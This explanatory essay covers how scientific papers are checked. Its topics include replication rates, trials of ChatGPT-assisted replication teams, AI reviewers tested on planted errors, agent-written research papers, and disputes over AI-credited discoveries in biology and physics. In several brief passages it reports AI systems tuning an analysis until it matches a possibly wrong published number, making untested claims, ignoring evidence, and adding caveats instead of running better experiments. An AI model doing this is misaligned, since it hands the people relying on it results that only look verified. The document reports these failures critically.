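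A reader can find that slip in seconds. But the 34,700 figure depends on measurements of the plastic and on assumptions about how much of the chemical gets into food, and nobody can confirm it without testing utensils in a laboratory. Unlike a formal proof, which contains everything the kernel needs to check it, an empirical paper reports on events outside the paper, so it can read just as well if an instrument was faulty or somebody mixed up two samples.

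Even when the data are right, researchers have to decide how to analyze them. Suppose a study of a treatment that does nothing involves ten yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to leave out people who skipped a question. That allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different analyses. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, each has a 5 percent chance of showing an effect that isn't there, so on average about 51 will. A researcher who reports one of these may have made no mistake in the arithmetic or the code.

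Papers often leave out decisions made during the analysis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes repeated attempts by AI agents to redo a published analysis of international survey data. Four decisions appeared in neither the original paper nor its supplement. One was how to treat people whose household income was recorded as 999,996, a code for "no answer." The agents made different defensible choices, and the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000 from run to run. The archived code for the original analysis settled all four questions.

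Volunteers can do many useful checks from a desk, but each one leaves something open:

| Question | What the checker needs | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cited sources support the claims? | The sources | Whether the sources are right |
| Do the numbers add up? | The paper | Whether anyone measured them correctly |
| Does the code give the published results? | The code and data | Whether it is the right analysis |
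| Do other reasonable analyses agree? | The data and some knowledge of the field | Whether the data are sound |
| Does the claim fit established results? | The literature | Whether the claim is true |
| Does the finding hold in new data? | New participants, samples or experiments | Whether it holds under other conditions |

Computational reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data. Repeating a study with new data is much more demanding, and *ReplicatorBench* (2026) notes that most tests of AI agents have covered only computational reproduction. Published findings often fail both kinds of check. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), large replication projects confirmed 36 percent of the results they tested in psychology and 61 percent in experimental economics. In a 2018 study, researchers asked for the data and code behind 204 randomly chosen papers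 in *Science* and could reproduce the results of 26 percent.

Checking also takes a lot of work. *PaperRepro* (2026) mentions one project in which 347 researchers reproduced 110 social science papers, and another that took more than five years to replicate 100 psychology studies.

### Reproducing published results with and without AI

The Institute for Replication, which organizes checks of social science papers, ran a randomized trial to test whether AI could reduce this work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports on the trial, which took place at seven one-day events in 2024 and involved 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team received a published paper with its data and code and had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for coding errors, and suggest two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds under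 a different reasonable choice of method.

The organizers randomly assigned the teams to three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams could not read the paper or look at the code and data, but had to give everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
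| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams with two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The reproduction rates are weak evidence of whether the papers were right. The organizers had already reproduced the selected results, with only small changes such as correcting file paths. They had also deliberately included papers with known coding errors. A team could therefore match every published number in a paper whose analysis was seriously flawed.

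The figure of 37 percent is also a poor guide to current AI systems. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window, and people carried files back and forth but weren't supposed to read them. The organizers call the result a lower bound. It is more worrying that AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT distracted people, reassured them or used up their time.

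The institute offered participants co-authorship whatever their results, and they could leave early. This gave them less reason to cheat but also less reason to try hard. A participant's retrospective on the institute's events, *Replication Games*, suggests inviting only teams with a record of good work to a more prestigious event. It also warns that rewards could lead people to try to "break" a famous paper instead of testing it fairly.

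Coding agents, which can run programs and read the error messages, now do much better. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 221 tasks from four disciplines. Some of the studies could not be reproduced because data were missing. Claude Code did substantially better than Codex, with a reproduction rate of 78 percent according to K-Dense, a company blog. The gap between 37 and 78 percent is not an exact measure of progress, because the papers and rules were different.

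An agent can also reproduce a result that is wrong. The system in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) writes code, runs it, and sends any mismatch with the published numbers back to the model for another try. This helps recover decisions that the original paper left out. But if a published number is wrong, the model may keep changing its analysis until it gets the same number. A person checking the replication would want to see the first attempt as well as the last.

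In biomedicine, agents may fail before they can run the analysis. *ClaroAI-Bench* gives separate scores for finding the data, getting access to them, obtaining the code, rebuilding the software environment and matching the results in attempts to reproduce 35 papers. Agents can do more in computational physics, where the calculation is often the whole study. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them.

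### How many errors AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer can also read a paper without rerunning anything, but in 2025 this worked badly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a test on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of the errors, and only 6.1 percent of its reports, about one in 16, matched a known error.

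Newer tests plant errors in papers, so that the testers know exactly where they are. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They ranged from a typo or a wrong second decimal place to a citation for the opposite of what the source had found. All the preprints were newer than the models' training data. These are the shares of errors that three of the best systems found in astrophysics:

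| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code with detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |

Skepthical, the testers' own system, has to download the cited papers and compare them with the claims, which explains most of its lead on citations. Claude Code could have downloaded them too, but never did. It wrote its own programs to check numbers only when it had detailed instructions. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, it wrote none and found 28.8 percent of the errors. In machine learning, whose literature the models seem to know better, GPT-5.5 found 81.1 percent and Skepthical 76.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

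Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on copies without planted errors to measure false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10 percent of the reported problems were clearly false. Reported problems with the mathematics were much less reliable. For the stronger systems, 30 percent of these reports were false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning.

The low overall false-alarm rate calls for some caution because ambiguous complaints did not count as false, and AI models and programs made the judgments. A person checked the matching of reported problems to planted errors for only one paper and did not check the false alarms. Skepthical reported 106 problems in the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. The judges found only three clearly false, but the other 103 did not necessarily affect any conclusions.

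Older and smaller models report errors in almost every article. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors." Gemma 3 27B answered yes for nearly all the articles, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for more than 90 percent of those in six of the journals. An editor can't use answers that are nearly always yes to choose which papers to investigate.

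For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71, the most of any system, for 30 cents per paper. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, found 57 for about $50 per paper, including some that the other systems missed. Together, the systems found 93.

The seven that none of them found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration, a public plan that researchers file before collecting data. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked, so a careful referee would have asked for them.

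GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find 71 errors, and Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were right. If an expert needs ten minutes to assess a comment, 512 comments take about 85 hours, or more than a working day per paper. Combining systems adds to this work, since the 11 systems in Litvak's main comparison made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, presumably with many duplicates.

Better models may not fully explain the rise from 21 to 71 percent, because the tests also used different kinds of errors. The first test used errors that authors and referees had missed, while planted errors may be easier to find. Litvak had to discard his first set because the models found them too easily. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which also used AI to plant errors, warns that a model may plant the kinds of errors that models can detect. In a manual check of a sample, only 82.5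 percent of its planted errors were real errors, so the reviewers were probably right not to flag some of the errors they appeared to miss.

### What became of the Black Spatula Project

The mistake about the kitchen utensils inspired volunteers to look for more. After people showed that an AI model could have spotted the error in seconds, Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, proposed running a model on a thousand papers. His proposal became the Black Spatula Project, which had analyzed around 500 papers when Nature published *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025).

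The Black Spatula Project let volunteers use any model, asked them to save their prompts and results in shared spreadsheets, and invited experts to verify the reported errors. To find out which prompts worked, the group collected papers already known to be wrong, including some that their authors had withdrawn. Newman said in FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers* that the project soon became far more complicated than he had imagined, and that some of the questions it raised were "almost philosophical in nature."

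Black Spatula and a similar project, YesNoError, spent between 15 cents and a few dollars to read each paper, according to a *Nature* figure quoted in lennxa's *AI Checks Papers for Errors*. Confirming the errors was harder, and heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reported that most of those listed on YesNoError's website still needed a human check. Neither project seems to have published how many of its reports led to corrections, which would be the best measure of what they achieved.

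Posting error reports that nobody has checked also shifts work onto the papers' authors, who have to answer them. PubPeer's commenters can be wrong too, but a person has usually looked at the image before complaining about it. A list of unverified errors is useful to a specialist looking for papers to examine, but harmful if readers take it as a list of bad papers.

The search for errors has continued with newer AI systems. According to the summary of Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026), these agents are proving adept at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. Human attention is still scarce. Farach et al. (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, describe teams that used AI to write empirical papers against a deadline and produced material faster than they could evaluate it together.

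### Two papers by agents, judged by people who knew the answers

The First Proof organizers tested models on problems whose solutions were still secret. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to empirical research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

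They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and done all the engineering without help, apart from one software bug. They had also proposed ideas much like the authors' own first ones, but gave up on them after small tests and stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

One agent looked for signals inside a model that would show when new data differ too much from the model's training data. It tried six statistics of its own design, found no advantage in any of them, and concluded that there were no useful signals of this kind. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap." Statistics that the agent didn't try could still work.

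Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. One agent supplied a script that reproduced every number in its paper. Running the script would not have revealed the paper's fault, which was in what the agent concluded from the numbers.

The agents' AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. One wrote that a failure of six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage." But it listed serious objections like this one among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes other research in which agents made claims without testing them or ignored the evidence from tests.

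Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognized bad papers or rejected everything, because both papers were bad. The results therefore do not show that AI reviewers can replace the experts. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free service, had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The graders had co-written the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions. Two papers are a very small sample, although a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that other experts could disagree, and they plan to test newer models.

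Ordinary peer review would not have given a much firmer answer. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent a set of submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

### The enzyme system that a Copenhagen group already knew

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude discovered the enzyme system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. Scientists turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, into a tool for editing genes, so a similar system could be valuable.

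About 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, there were short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and the other for an unknown protein. Anthropic called the system ART. Human scientists did all the laboratory work.

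The announcement combines claims that need very different checks. Biologists who know which sequences to look at can confirm without lab work that the repeats and the two genes lie next to each other. They can't tell from the sequences alone what the system does, and Anthropic doesn't know either. It says early experiments suggest that ART, like CRISPR, may be programmable, but other laboratories would have to make the components and test them to confirm that.

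Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and said they deserved further study. Anthropic itself released his remarks, which support studying the system more than they support any claim about its use. On the day of the announcement, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new mechanism for editing genes.

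Anthropic's claim of novelty was limited from the start. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase. The company said Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a larger system. Amodei said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

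Within days, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen disputed that Claude had made the discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a report first published by *The New York Times*, says that his team had been sharing their research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work.

The match doesn't prove that Claude copied anything. Only private records could settle that, as with Tristan Buckmaster's complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Those records would have to show when the team shared its findings, whether Anthropic trained any model on those conversations, and what the 950 agents could read.

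Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first mentioned the system to Claude. This could help show whether the conversations were necessary for the discovery, but not what ART does in a cell. If that model also picked out ART, the conversations were not necessary. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model might just be worse at biology.

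### A physics paper that answered a different question

Theoretical physicists can often test a claim against established results without doing an experiment. In late 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* and said its main idea came from GPT-5. Greg Brockman of OpenAI promoted the paper. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu explains that he used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max, with some models generating steps of the research and others verifying them.

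The paper is about whether quantum mechanics has to be linear. In a linear theory, if a system is in a combination of two states, one can work out the future of each state separately and add the results. Physicists have long considered nonlinear alternatives, but these risk violating relativity by allowing signals faster than light. GPT-5 proposed a way to detect such a violation using the Tomonaga–Schwinger equations, which advance a quantum system through time one region of space at a time. Roughly, the test is whether changing the order in which two distant regions are advanced changes the result.

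Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London examined the paper in a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop*. At first he had no reason to think it was wrong. He accepted that the mathematics was technically correct, but objected that the test was unrelated to the problem it was supposed to solve and that physicists had answered the question decades earlier.

A formal rebuttal, *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed in December. It shows that GPT-5's criterion instead tests whether the theory's basic equation is built from local ingredients. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified the correct criterion 35 years earlier.

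A toy example shows why the difference matters. Alice and Bob are far apart and share many pairs of entangled particles. Alice can measure hers in two ways. One leaves each of Bob's particles pointing up or down at random, and the other leaves each pointing left or right at random. In ordinary quantum mechanics, no measurement by Bob can tell these two mixtures apart, so Alice can't use her choice of measurement to send him a message.

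Suppose an invented nonlinear rule leaves up and down alone but turns both left and right into up. If Alice measures the first way, Bob finds about half of his particles pointing up. If she measures the second way, he finds all of them pointing up. With ten pairs, he would mistake the first case for the second only once in 1,024 tries, so he learns her choice almost at once, however far away she is. The rule acts only on the particle in front of Bob, so it would still pass a test for local ingredients.

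Neither Hsu's verifying models nor the journal's referees had stopped the paper. According to Kajuri's *AI's First Physics Paper*, the reasoning behind Hsu's method is that an idea is probably good if the models come to agree on it. But models can agree that a derivation is correct without checking whether it answers the question. Oppenheim found the fault by comparing the criterion with the problem and with the older literature, which required expertise but no laboratory.

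Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* quotes Oppenheim's later, harsher judgment that AI had gone from miscounting letters to "contributing incorrect ideas to published physics papers." Hsu had been unusually open about how he used the models and had himself warned about this kind of failure. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he compared working with AI to collaborating with a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss.
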